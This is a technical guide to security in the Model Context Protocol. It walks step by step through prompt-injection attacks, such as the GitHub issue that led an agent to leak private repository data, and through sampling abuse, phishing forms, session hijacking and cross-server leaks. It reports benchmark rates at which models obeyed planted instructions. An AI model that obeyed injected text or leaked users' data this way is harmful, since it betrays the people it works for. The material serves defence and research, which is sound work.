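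The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but developers must work out what a safe input is for each tool. Syed's document, an individual proposal that expired on 3 December 2026, also states, incorrectly, that MCP has no binding security requirements.

### Checking arguments before they run

The input schema in a tool definition gives the server a simple way to start. The invoice server's schema accepts any text as the `month`. A stricter version accepts only a year and a month:

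```json
"month": {"type": "string",
          "pattern": "^20[0-9]{2}-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])$"}
```

A schema that restricts an argument to a fixed pattern can accept "2026-03" and reject a value with a command attached. The server has to enforce the schema itself, since an attacker may use a client that skips the check. This takes little effort, but it works only for arguments with a predictable form. A pattern cannot distinguish a safe web address from one that redirects to an internal system, or a harmless script from a harmful one.

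NSA therefore recommends that servers also check whether a value makes sense in the setting where they will use it. In its example, an attacker could use a mathematics tool's `context` parameter to make the tool read or write files while the mathematical input and output look normal.

Another approach is to warn the model. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) tested SpellSmith, a system that adds a description of a tool's specific weakness to its definition and has the model review each call before making it. Attacks through arguments succeeded in 56.6% of trials without a defence, 6.7% with the descriptions alone, 2.2% with the review alone and 0.04% with both. Describing the wrong weakness still reduced the rate to 9.9%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model more cautious in general. The method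 does not repair the server, so an attacker can still bypass the model by calling the Pinot server directly.

Arguments can also leak on the way to the server. The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets a server choose which arguments are copied into HTTP headers. The protocol advises developers not to do this with passwords, tokens or personal data, because machines between the client and the server can read the headers.

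### Flaws in single tools and chains of tools

A tool that is safe by itself can be dangerous in combination with another. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. `execute_command` runs shell commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word, such as the one for deleting files. `write_file` saves text to a file. An attacker can use `write_file` to save a script containing the forbidden command, then use `execute_command` to run it. The filter doesn't block the script because it doesn't check the contents of files.

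Ordinary code analysis follows the calls that functions make to each other. It misses this flaw because neither tool calls the other, and only the model or the user decides to use them in sequence. Zha and colleagues built a system, SCAN-MCP, to find such chains:

1. It finds the code that handles each tool. A language model suggests matches, and the program checks them against the source.
2. It extracts that code along with any local functions it uses.
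3. The model identifies where outside data enters each tool and which risky operations the tool performs.
4. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether one could supply data to the other or make its use possible. The program then keeps chains of up to four tools that begin with outside data and end in a risky operation.
5. The model drafts an attack and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. This counts as a report.
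6. For a sample of servers, the researchers carried out the attacks on an isolated machine. They confirmed a report only if the predicted effect occurred.

The system analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains. Injection accounted for 8,669 reports and SSRF for 3,067. The researchers then drew a sample of 100 servers and compared SCAN-MCP with other methods:

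| Method | Single-tool flaws, confirmed/reported | Chains, confirmed/reported | Share of reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 105/130 | 19/20 | 82.7% |
| The same language model, given the raw code | 58/118 | 6/8 | 50.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 70/191 | 0/0 | 36.7% |
| Semgrep, a rule-based scanner | 27/141 | 0/0 | 19.2% |

The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. To test whether the chains were necessary, Zha and colleagues tried to produce each effect with the last tool alone, and failed in all 19 cases. A reviewer who examined those tools one at a time would therefore probably have missed the problem.

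In another confirmed case, a server controlled a web browser. The model opened an attacker's page, clicked its upload button and supplied the path of a sensitive local file, which the browser sent to the attacker. The server's maintainers first ruled the report out of scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handles file paths.

The 82.7% shouldn't be applied to all 27,123 reports, because servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the chain reports but none of the 20 that the researchers checked. Some reports may also describe the same defect. SCAN-MCP also missed real flaws. With its filters off, it found 44 more confirmed flaws in the sample, but produced hundreds of reports that the researchers couldn't confirm. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, so some will have changed since.

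SCAN-MCP covers only chains within one server. The two tools in the script example could come from different servers, and then neither developer could see the whole chain. Only the host has the full list of tools available together.

### From a public issue to private data

The result of a call takes the opposite route. If the accountant asks about an invoice, the server might return this:

```json
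{"id": 4, "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "Invoice 881. Total: 420.00. Note: [text written by the supplier]"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The server wrote part of the text and the supplier wrote the rest, but both arrive in the same field. Error messages can also contain outside text, and clients should pass a tool's errors to the model so it can correct its call.

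*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 92.3% of the tools it examined did not clean outside data before returning it. Their developers seem to have treated any valid reply from a service as safe, even when strangers had written its contents. The study recommends returning less text. For example, if an accountant needs only a total, the server can leave out the supplier's note. If the note is needed, the server should return it in a separate field and label its source.

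The best-known attack through tool results involves GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company demonstrated the attack on a test account with one public repository and several private ones:

1. The attacker files an issue in the public repository. The text asks for more information about the project's author and tells the reader to look in the author's other repositories.
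2. The owner, who has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, asks it to look at the open issues.
3. The model calls a tool to fetch the issues, and the attacker's text enters its context.
4. The model follows the instructions and reads the private repositories. The server allows this because the owner's token covers them.
5. The model opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. It includes what the model found.
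6. The attacker reads the pull request, which is public.

The leaked details included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very new. Claude Desktop asks users to approve each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Every tool worked as its developer intended, so Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination that makes the attack possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The attack fails if any one of these is missing.

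GitHub has since made this attack harder. In August 2025, it began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks the theft of credentials, but not of other private data such as salaries. Later that year, GitHub began removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues, which does not affect visible instructions (GitHub, 2025).

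GitHub's optional lockdown mode would have been more effective. In a public repository, it hides text written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code, so the model could not have opened the attacker's issue. It also hides bug reports written by honest strangers, which the owner often wants to read. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a later flaw in lockdown mode, in which a server shared by several users over HTTP made every user's lockdown queries with the first user's credentials.

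### How often newer models follow planted instructions

Two 2026 benchmarks measured attacks of this kind on more recent models. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average. Newer models were not always safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was also 8.4%, but it completed only 52.6% of its ordinary tasks when they contained an injection, down from 75.0%. An attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work may therefore succeed even against a resistant model.

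*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reported much higher rates for most models: 66.2% for GPT-5.2, 58.1% for GPT-5.4, 56.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest of these rates, 9.5%. One of the most effective attacks, which changed the recipient of an e-mail, succeeded up to 88.2% of the time. DTap lists three models in two agent frameworks, and the framework changed their rates by at most three percentage points.

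The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 was more than four times as high in DTap as in *INFUSE*. A single rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's vulnerability unless the tested attacks resemble those it will face. A host that handles private data should assume that some injections will work.

### Why several connections are worse than one

One server may supply the part of the lethal trifecta that another lacks. Suppose the accountant's invoice server gives the model private data and suppliers' notes but cannot send anything out. Connecting an e-mail server completes the trifecta, even though neither server has a flaw. Each new server can form dangerous combinations with those already connected.

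Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure how much MCP itself adds to the risk. They adapted 710 attack scenarios from two existing benchmarks and wrote 137 for MCP, for a total of 847. They ran the attacks on agents that used MCP servers for files, code, databases and messages, and on agents that called equivalent functions directly, keeping the tools' behaviour, the injected text and the prompting strategy the same. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

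| Attack | Direct function calls | MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a data source | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, MCP raises attack success by 23–41%, but the results show gaps of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. In relative terms, the overall rate rose by 100%. The MCP scenarios also included attacks through sampling, which have no equivalent with direct calls, so the overall rates for MCP and direct calls may not cover the same attacks.

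It is also unclear why the protocol would make such a difference. A model receives only the text that the host takes from MCP's messages. If that text was the same in both conditions, the model should have responded in much the same way. The gap may come from how the test system presented the tools and results. If so, it could be smaller with other hosts.

The results for different numbers of servers are more useful, because every test used MCP. The attacker controlled one server in each:

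| Connected servers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Attacks that also compromised another server's operations | Not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

Newer models may have lower rates, but the reason for the increase still applies to any host that puts all its servers' text into one context.

*MCPHunt* (2026) tested how often five models moved data between servers in violation of a policy. The rates ranged from 11.5% to 41.3%. How the data moved predicted violations better than which model was used. This suggests that operators can reduce leaks by changing which tools they connect, as well as by choosing a better model.

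The two studies differ on how much instructions to the model help. Maloyan and Namiot told their models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, and the success rate of cross-server attacks fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. In *MCPHunt*, prompts reduced violations to as little as 0.3%, although the effect varied between models. The studies used different models and measured different things. Such an instruction is easy to add, but the host should not rely on it, because the model can still ignore it.

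### Limiting what a call can do

Argument checks protect the server's machine, but they would not have stopped the GitHub attack, in which every argument was valid. Other controls limit the damage after an attacker has influenced the model.

The NSA recommends sandboxing each tool with the operating system's security features and sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy. This limits command injection and SSRF, but someone has to maintain the rules, and overly strict rules break the tool. A sandbox would not have stopped the leak on GitHub, because the data went to GitHub itself, which the server has to contact.

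A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the attack, because the model could not have read the private ones. The NSA points out that users of the GitHub server often granted access to everything. Narrow tokens are less convenient because the owner has to create and renew more of them, and a task that needs several repositories will fail until someone extends the access.

A host can also load fewer tools. GitHub lets users name the individual tools they want, so an owner who only wants to read issues can leave out those that write. The model then can't open a pull request, whatever it has read. Loading fewer tools also saves money. GitHub found that loading 3 to 10 tools instead of the default set reduced the text in the model's context by about 60–90%. The owner still needs a narrow token, because anyone who steals the token can use it without the host.

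Approval prompts let the user stop a call that the other controls allow. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients ask before sensitive operations and show the arguments, so that the user can see what data the call would send. But this works only if the user understands each request, and too many prompts encourage people to choose "Always Allow". A host can reserve prompts for calls that send data out or change something, and let the model read public information without asking.

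### Limiting data flow between servers

The remaining option is to control where data may go once the model has read it. Invariant Labs published a rule that lets an agent access only one repository per session, meaning one run of the agent rather than an MCP session. The rule blocks a call if its repository differs from the one in earlier calls. This would have stopped the GitHub attack when the model tried to access the private repositories, but it also prevents the owner from comparing two projects in one conversation.

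The same idea can work across servers. In this hypothetical example, the accountant's host keeps track of what has entered the conversation:

| Event | Host's response |
|---|---|
| The model reads the customer list | Records that the conversation contains private data |
| The model reads a supplier's invoice | Records that the conversation contains text from outside |
| The model calls `send_email` with an unfamiliar address | Holds the call and asks the accountant, because all three parts of the trifecta are present |

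The host does not have to recognise the malicious sentence, but it will also interrupt the accountant when the e-mail is an ordinary reply to the supplier. Checking whether the e-mail contains customer data would reduce these interruptions, but a simple text comparison can miss data that the model has rephrased or translated. *MCPHunt* found fewer violations with a guard that tracks data between servers, but the trial was small and used only one model.

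Maloyan and Namiot measured what such limits cost. They applied three levels of isolation to cross-server attacks and to ordinary tasks:

| Data passing between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Requiring approval cut the attack success rate by 29.6 percentage points and task completion by 6.8. Blocking all transfers cut the attack success rate by another 23 points, but task completion fell by 25.6. With all transfers blocked, a model cannot, for example, read a settings file through one server and then query a database through another.

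The middle option looks like the best compromise, and AttestMCP, the paper's proposed extension to MCP, uses it by default. But almost a third of the attacks still succeeded, even though the researchers assumed that users read every prompt carefully. If users approve out of habit, the success rate could be closer to the 61.3% without isolation.

An organisation can avoid part of this trade-off by deciding in advance which servers to group together. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that tools for public information are kept apart from those for health or financial records. The accountant could use one assistant with the invoice server and no way to send data out, and another with e-mail and web search but no customer data. Work within one group then needs no prompts about transfers. When a task needs both assistants, the accountant has to move the information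 by hand and can see what is leaving.

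## Requests from the server to the model and the user

In an ordinary tool call, the client sends a request and the server responds. MCP also lets the server send its own requests while it handles a call. *Sampling* requests text from the host's model, and *elicitation* requests information from the user. A malicious server can use sampling to run its own prompts on the user's account, and elicitation to show a form to a user who trusts the host.

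### A sampling request, step by step

Sampling lets a server use a language model without having its own account with a model provider. Suppose the accountant's invoice server wants to sort each invoice into an expense category. Under the 2025-11-25 revision, it could send this request during an export:

```json
{"id": "srv-2", "method": "sampling/createMessage",
 "params": {"systemPrompt": "You sort invoices into expense categories.",
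            "messages": [{"role": "user",
              "content": {"type": "text",
                "text": "Invoice 881, office chairs, 420.00. Which category?"}}],
            "maxTokens": 50}}
```

The server wrote all of this, including the message with the role `user`. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2025) describes the exchange, in which the host has several chances to intervene:

| Step | What the host can do |
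|---|---|
| 1. The client declares the `sampling` capability in the handshake | **Refuse:** leave it out, and the server may not ask |
| 2. The server sends its request | **Refuse:** reject requests that are too long or too frequent |
| 3. The host presents the request to the user | **Show, edit or refuse** the prompt |
| 4. The host chooses a model and sends it the prompt | **Edit:** use a different model from the one the server suggested |
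| 5. The model writes a completion, and the host presents it to the user | **Show, edit or refuse** the completion |
| 6. The client returns the completion, and the server finishes the tool call | **Show** the tool result, which now enters the conversation |

Under the 2026-07-28 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) also allows the client to change or ignore the system prompt without telling the server.

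Both revisions recommend but do not require the user's reviews in steps 3 and 5, so a host can send every request straight to the model and still comply with MCP. If the host asks for both reviews every time and the server sends one request per invoice, an export of 41 invoices produces 82 prompts, and the accountant will probably stop reading them.

The optional `includeContext` field makes a request riskier. With it, a server can ask the host to add text from the server's own earlier exchanges or from all connected servers. Because the model's completion goes back to the server, a malicious invoice server could use the field to obtain text from an accountant's e-mail. The host adds no such text by default and may ignore the field, and the MCP specification has discouraged its use since the 2025-11-25 revision.

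The other field, `tools`, lets the server attach tool definitions. The model replies with tool calls, the server runs them and sends the results in a new sampling request, and this repeats until the model has finished. The Model Context Protocol proposal for this feature describes it as a way for servers to run their own agentic loops "using the client's tokens", so the user pays for them. The attached definitions don't have to match the server's tool list, so a host that pins approved definitions has to check these separately.

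### Unit 42's three demonstrations

In December 2025, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated three attacks through sampling. The researchers built a malicious server with a code-summarising tool and connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which they did not name. When the user asked for a summary, the server sent the model a sampling request containing the code and hidden instructions.

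The server stole model usage by adding an instruction to write a fictional story after the summary. The model produced about 1,000 extra words, which the user paid for. The user saw only the summary because this assistant condensed each tool result before displaying it. The story appeared only in the server's output log.

The server altered the conversation by instructing the model to include an instruction in its answer. The server received that answer and returned it to the conversation as a tool result. When the user asked a follow-up question, the assistant replied in the style of a pirate. An attacker could plant a more harmful instruction in the same way.

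For the hidden tool call, the server told the model to save its answer with a tool called `writeFile`, and the assistant wrote the file to the user's machine. The answer mentioned this in the middle of the summary, where the user was unlikely to notice it.

Unit 42 tested one assistant and did not measure success rates. Some of the harm did not require sampling. The malicious server could have put the pirate instruction directly into its tool result. The server also supplied the `writeFile` tool, and a local server can usually write files without a model's help. The hidden call would matter more if `writeFile` belonged to another server, which the researchers consider possible. Sampling adds a distinct risk because it gives the server the model's output, so an attacker can run unrelated work on the victim's account.

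Limits on length and frequency address the theft directly because they work however the attacker words the request. Unit 42 recommends both. It also recommends keeping the conversation history out of sampling requests and requiring approval before the model uses any tool in response to one. It suggests scanning requests for typical injection phrases too, but an attacker can reword these.

### Success rates and missing labels

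Maloyan and Namiot did measure success rates, as part of their comparison of MCP with direct function calls. Attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time overall, more often than any other type they tested:

| Result of the attack | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 58.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Sent out sensitive data | 42.1% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| Persisted across sessions | 31.7% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

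Newer models may resist injected instructions better. The rates of data theft also depend on the host, because a model can reveal only what the host gives it. If the host passes on only the server's messages, there is little to steal. The paper does not explain how an injected instruction survived into a later session.

The researchers also examined the interfaces of Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9, a coding assistant. None of the three visibly distinguished messages in sampling requests from messages the user had typed. However, the paper does not report whether those versions supported sampling, and a host without sampling support would have no such messages to label.

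The AttestMCP extension that Maloyan and Namiot propose would attach the server's identity to each sampling request so that the host can tell who wrote it. With the whole extension in place, the success rate of sampling attacks fell to 11.3%. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who try to get around the extension.

In MCP, the client declares the `sampling` capability to show that it is willing to answer sampling requests from the server. The paper's example of a handshake mistakenly lists `sampling` among the server's capabilities. The researchers also rely on this mistake when they argue that a server could declare only `resources` (data for the host to read) and later send sampling requests, gaining a power it never declared. Servers don't declare sampling, so a server does not escalate its privileges by sending such a request. If the client never declared sampling, the request breaks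 the protocol's rules, and a client that answers it has a bug.

A narrower concern remains, because a client that declares sampling under the 2025-11-25 revision makes it available to the connected server for the whole session, whatever the server's tools are for. The host runs a separate client for each server, so it can limit this by declaring sampling only to servers the user trusts. The mistake does not affect the researchers' point about labels, because a server can still write messages in the user's role.

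### Phishing through forms and links

Elicitation has a *form mode* and a *URL mode*. In form mode, the server supplies a message and a list of fields, and the host displays them. A malicious invoice server could interrupt an export with "Your login has expired. Enter your accounting password to continue." The form would appear in an application the accountant trusts, at a moment when a question seems normal.

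The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from using forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment details, but a malicious server can ignore this rule. Clients can check the form fields for suspicious words, but an attacker can avoid detection by calling a password a "confirmation code". The rule also permits requests for names and e-mail addresses, so a server can collect personal data without breaking it.

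The client therefore has to help the user judge the request. It must show which server sent it, let the user change the answers before sending them, and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. A host can also display a fixed warning beside every form that the user should never enter a password there.

URL mode, which the 2025-11-25 revision introduced, is for collecting secrets. The server sends a link to a web page where the user enters the secret, so it does not pass through the client or the model. This keeps the secret out of the host's logs, but a malicious server can still steal it by linking to a fake login page.

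Clients must show the user the full address of a page and get consent before opening it. They must not fetch the page in advance, and must open it in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading what the user types. They should also highlight the domain, so that the user notices that `accounting.example.attacker.test` belongs to `attacker.test`, and warn about addresses that use lookalike characters.

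An attacker can also use an honest server for phishing. For example, Alice, the attacker, might get Bob to open a link that the server made for her. The newer revision of the Model Context Protocol suggests that the server link first to its own page, which checks that the person in the browser made the tool call, for example with a login cookie, before forwarding them to the outside service. Bob would fail this check because the server made the link for Alice.

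### Panels inside the host

MCP Apps is an optional extension that lets a server display an interactive panel, such as a chart or form, inside the host. *MCP Apps* (Salomon, Yosef and Chafik, 2025) proposed it as a common standard to replace several incompatible ones. The server provides the panel as a web page. When the model calls the matching tool, the host loads the page in a sandboxed frame, a restricted area within the host's window, and passes the tool's arguments and result to the page.

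According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the frame that holds a server's panel cannot access the host's page, cookies or storage. The server lists the outside domains the panel needs, and the host blocks all others. The panel exchanges messages with the host, and can use them to call the server's tools, open a link, post to the chat or change the model's context.

| What a malicious panel might try | Does the frame prevent it? |
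|---|---|
| Read the host's page, cookies or stored data | Yes |
| Send data to a domain the server did not list | Yes, if the host enforces the list |
| Send data to a domain the server did list | No; a malicious server can list its own |
| Return what the user types to the server through a tool call | No; the host may require approval |
| Add text to the conversation or the model's context | No; the host may ask the user or refuse |
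| Imitate a login page or one of the host's own dialogs | No |

For example, a malicious invoice server could show the accountant a panel that looks like the accounting service's login page. When the accountant enters a password, the panel sends it to the server as an argument in a tool call. The panel doesn't need any outside domain, and the server can hide the tool from the model. Hosts can supply their colours and fonts so that panels match the host's interface, which also makes the host easier to imitate.

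The Model Context Protocol specification for MCP Apps lists phishing as a threat and recommends that hosts clearly mark the edge of the frame that displays a server's page. A host can decline the page's request to fill the whole window, where the user might not see that edge. The server has to supply the page in advance, so the host can also inspect it before displaying it. But the page may load scripts from domains the server listed, and the server's operator can change those scripts after the inspection.

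Panels have the same labelling problem as sampling. A panel can post a message with the role `user`, and the specification recommends that the host add it to the conversation in that role. The host does not have to ask the user first. A careful host would at least label such messages as coming from the panel.

### How a server asks under the 2026 revision

Under the 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server that needs input returns `input_required` instead of sending the client a request. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* allows this only when the client is calling a tool, fetching a prompt template or reading a resource.

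Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to pay invoice 881. The client calls a tool named `pay_invoice`. The server looks up the supplier's bank account and needs a confirmation, so it ends the call with this reply:

```json
{"id": 7, "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {"confirm": {
     "method": "elicitation/create",
     "params": {"mode": "form",
       "message": "Pay 420.00 to Example Office Ltd?",
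       "requestedSchema": {"type": "object",
         "properties": {"pay": {"type": "boolean"}}}}}},
   "requestState": "eyJkYXRhIjog..."}}
```

The client shows the question and sends the call again with the answer (`_meta` omitted):

```json
{"id": 8, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
   "name": "pay_invoice",
   "arguments": {"invoice": "881"},
   "inputResponses": {"confirm": {"action": "accept",
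                                  "content": {"pay": true}}},
   "requestState": "eyJkYXRhIjog..."}}
```

After the redesign, a server can send the user a form only during a call. The redesign does not restrict what a server can request during a call, and sampling requests contain the same fields as before. Unit 42's attacks all began with a tool call that the user wanted, so they could still work on a host that supports sampling.

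According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the client in the official Python library repeats the call automatically, for up to 10 rounds by default. The developer supplies one function to answer each kind of question. If the elicitation function accepts everything, as in the documentation's short example, the user never sees the questions. An "accept" therefore doesn't prove to the server that a person agreed.

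Some libraries still send real requests to the client on connections that use an older revision. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes how the Ruby library does this by default, translating each question into the older form and linking it to the client's original request. A server developer can therefore write the tool once for both revisions, but older clients still need to handle incoming requests safely.

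### Protecting requestState

In the example, `requestState` holds the supplier's bank account number, so the server doesn't have to remember it between the two calls. Clients normally return the value unchanged, but whoever controls the client can edit it. A dishonest employee could replace the supplier's account number with their own, confirm the payment and receive the money.

MCP requires servers to treat `requestState` as if it came from an attacker. If changing it could affect permissions, access to data or what the server does, the server must be able to detect the change. It can do this with a keyed signature such as HMAC, a short code calculated from `requestState` and a secret key. Anyone who alters `requestState` without the key cannot calculate the matching code.

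The signature alone shows only that the server created the value. Without further checks, an employee could copy the value from a manager's call or attach the value for one invoice to the payment of another. The server should therefore also sign the user's identity, an expiry time and the details of the original call. In Python:

```python
import base64, hashlib, hmac, json, time

def sign(body):
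    return hmac.new(KEY, body, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()

def seal(data, user, tool, args):
    body = json.dumps({"data": data, "user": user, "tool": tool,
                       "args": args, "expires": time.time() + 600}).encode()
    return base64.urlsafe_b64encode(body).decode() + "." + sign(body)

def unseal(state, user, tool, args):
    encoded, signature = state.split(".")
    body = base64.urlsafe_b64decode(encoded)
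    if not hmac.compare_digest(signature, sign(body)):
        raise ValueError("changed or forged")
    saved = json.loads(body)
    if [saved["user"], saved["tool"], saved["args"]] != [user, tool, args]:
        raise ValueError("wrong user or wrong call")
    if time.time() > saved["expires"]:
        raise ValueError("expired")
    return saved["data"]
```

`KEY` is a long random value stored only on the server. The server calls `seal` before it sends the question and `unseal` when the client repeats the call. It must take `user` only from the access token it has just checked. The client can still read the signed data, so if the bank account must stay private, the server has to encrypt the data as well as sign it.

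These checks don't stop the same user from sending the same valid call twice within ten minutes, which could pay the invoice twice. MCP requires a server to enforce single use itself when repeating a call would matter. The invoice server could record that it has paid invoice 881 and refuse a second payment, but it would then have to store some state between calls.

The Model Context Protocol Python library encrypts `requestState` and makes these checks by default, apart from single use. It also ties each answer to the exact question, so an answer does not count if the server has since changed the wording. Developers still have to watch for several gaps:

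- The low-level version of the library protects nothing until the developer turns the feature on.
- The default key exists only in one running process. A service that runs several copies needs a shared key, or one copy will reject what another created.
- If a separate proxy handles logins, the library doesn't know who the user is and skips that check, unless the developer supplies the identity.
- If the access token's checker doesn't supply a user identifier, the library ties the value only to the client application. With client ID metadata documents, everyone who uses that application has the same client ID, so the check can't tell them apart.

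### What the deprecation of sampling changes

The 2026-07-28 revision deprecates sampling, and Model Context Protocol recommends that servers contact a model provider directly instead. If sampling is removed, servers could no longer run prompts on the user's account or receive the results. The options for including other servers' context will be removed at the same time as sampling or earlier.

Sampling remains fully functional during the deprecation window, which lasts until at least 28 July 2027, and older connections can keep using it after that. Hosts can opt out sooner, because a host that never declares the capability doesn't have to answer sampling requests. Under the newer revision, the client declares its capabilities with every request, so a host can allow sampling for one tool call and not for the next.

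The replacement reduces privacy. With sampling, the host can show the accountant the prompt and choose which model reads the invoices. A server that contacts a provider directly chooses the model itself, and the host can't see which company receives the data.

The deprecation does not cover elicitation or MCP Apps. Servers can still show users forms, links and panels, and panels can still post messages in the user's role.

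## Session IDs and the state handles that replaced them

HTTP treats every request as separate. If a remote server needs to remember something between two tool calls, the second request has to contain a value that points back to the first. An access token isn't enough, because it identifies only the user, who may have several conversations open at once. The value that links the requests could be a session ID under revisions up to 2025-11-25, and it can be a state handle under the 2026-07-28 revision.

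A session ID and a state handle each select a record stored on the server. Either one works as a bearer token if the server lets anyone who presents it use the record.

### Impersonation with a session ID

Suppose the accountant's invoice server uses the 2025-11-25 revision and checks the access token only during the handshake:

1. The accountant connects. The server checks the token, creates a session ID and records that it belongs to the accountant.
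2. An attacker guesses the session ID or finds it, for example in a log that includes request headers.
3. The attacker sends a tool call with the session ID but no token.
4. The server looks up the ID, finds the accountant's name and runs the call with the accountant's access.

MCP's security guidance for that revision forbids servers from using sessions for authentication. A server that implements authorisation must verify every request and use unpredictable session IDs. The guidance also recommends storing each session under both the user's identity and the session ID.

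Alexander (2026) reports in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that the session manager in MCP's official Python library selected sessions by ID alone, without checking that the user making the request had created the session. An attacker with an ordinary account and someone else's session ID could therefore take over that session, even if the server checked every token.

### Event injection through a shared queue

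A busy service usually runs several copies of its server behind a load balancer. The accountant's client might have a stream open to copy A when its next request goes to copy B. If B has a message for that stream, it can put the message in a shared queue under the session ID, and A then collects and delivers it. The 2025-11-25 guidance describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The attacker sends copy B a request with the accountant's session ID.
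2. B processes the request without checking who sent it, and puts the resulting message in the queue.
3. A checks the queue for the accountant's session and finds the message.
4. A sends it to the accountant's client, which treats it as part of its own exchange.

Resumable streams allow a variation in which the attacker calls a tool and disconnects before the result arrives. The server saves the result, and the accountant's client may receive it the next time it resumes the stream. An attacker could also trigger a change to the tool list, leaving the client with tools the accountant did not know about.

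The server can prevent this by storing messages under both the user and the session ID, and reading the user's identity from the token on each request. The attacker's message then goes into a queue under the attacker's own name, which A never reads when it fetches messages for the accountant.

### The oatpp-mcp flaw

An attacker can inject messages even if there is only one copy of the server. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes such a flaw in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP support to the C++ web framework Oat++. The flaw affected its HTTP+SSE transport, the older way of connecting to remote servers. The client opens a stream with a GET request, and the server replies with an address that contains a session ID. The client then sends its requests to that address and receives all the responses on the stream.

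For the session ID, oatpp-mcp used the memory address of the object in which it stored the session. Programs often reuse a memory address after freeing it, and an attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker quickly opens and closes many sessions and records their IDs.
2. The victim's client connects, and the server stores the new session at one of the freed addresses. The attacker therefore already has its ID.
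3. The attacker sends requests with that ID. The server processes them and sends the responses to the victim's stream.
4. The victim's client accepts a response only if its number matches a request that is still waiting. Clients usually number their requests in order from a low starting point, so the attacker sends many requests with low numbers until one matches.

JFrog demonstrated the attack on a test server that recommended Python packages. When a user asked Claude to find a package for image processing, Claude presented the package the attacker had chosen and dropped the server's response to the user's own request. A developer who installed that package could have run malicious code.

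The attacker can change what the victim's model reads but can't see the responses, which all go to the victim. The attacker also can't write a response directly, so they need a tool or prompt that returns text they can influence, as the package server did. If a server relied on the session ID for authentication, the attacker could also call tools that change data.

JFrog's formal advisory, *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025), rates the severity 6.8 out of 10 and gives no mitigation. The attacker must be able to reach the server over the network, and stdio connections are not affected.

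JFrog recommends that servers generate session IDs with a cryptographically secure random generator and at least 128 bits of randomness, and that sessions expire. A memory address can be as long as a random ID, but its length does not help if an attacker can find out which values the server will reuse. JFrog also recommends that clients use unpredictable request numbers and reject any response of an unexpected type. These client measures give users some protection if the operator has not fixed the server.

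### Responses sent to the wrong client

A server can also mix up its clients even when no one is attacking it. In February 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript library disclosed two such flaws under one identifier, CVE-2026-25536. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes both.

The first occurs when a server uses one transport object, the part of the library that handles the connection, for several clients. The object keeps a list of which response belongs to which connection, sorted only by request number. The library's clients all count up from 0, so two of them will often use the same number at the same time:

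1. The accountant's client sends request 3, for the March invoices. The server notes that response 3 belongs to the accountant's connection.
2. Before the invoices are ready, a client from another company sends its own request 3. The server overwrites the note.
3. The server finishes the accountant's request and sends the invoices to the other company.

The second flaw occurs when several transports share one server object, which keeps a reference only to the last one to connect. A progress notification or a question meant for the accountant can then go to someone else. During a call, this causes a silent leak if the request numbers match and an error if they don't. A notification sent outside any call always goes to the client that connected last.

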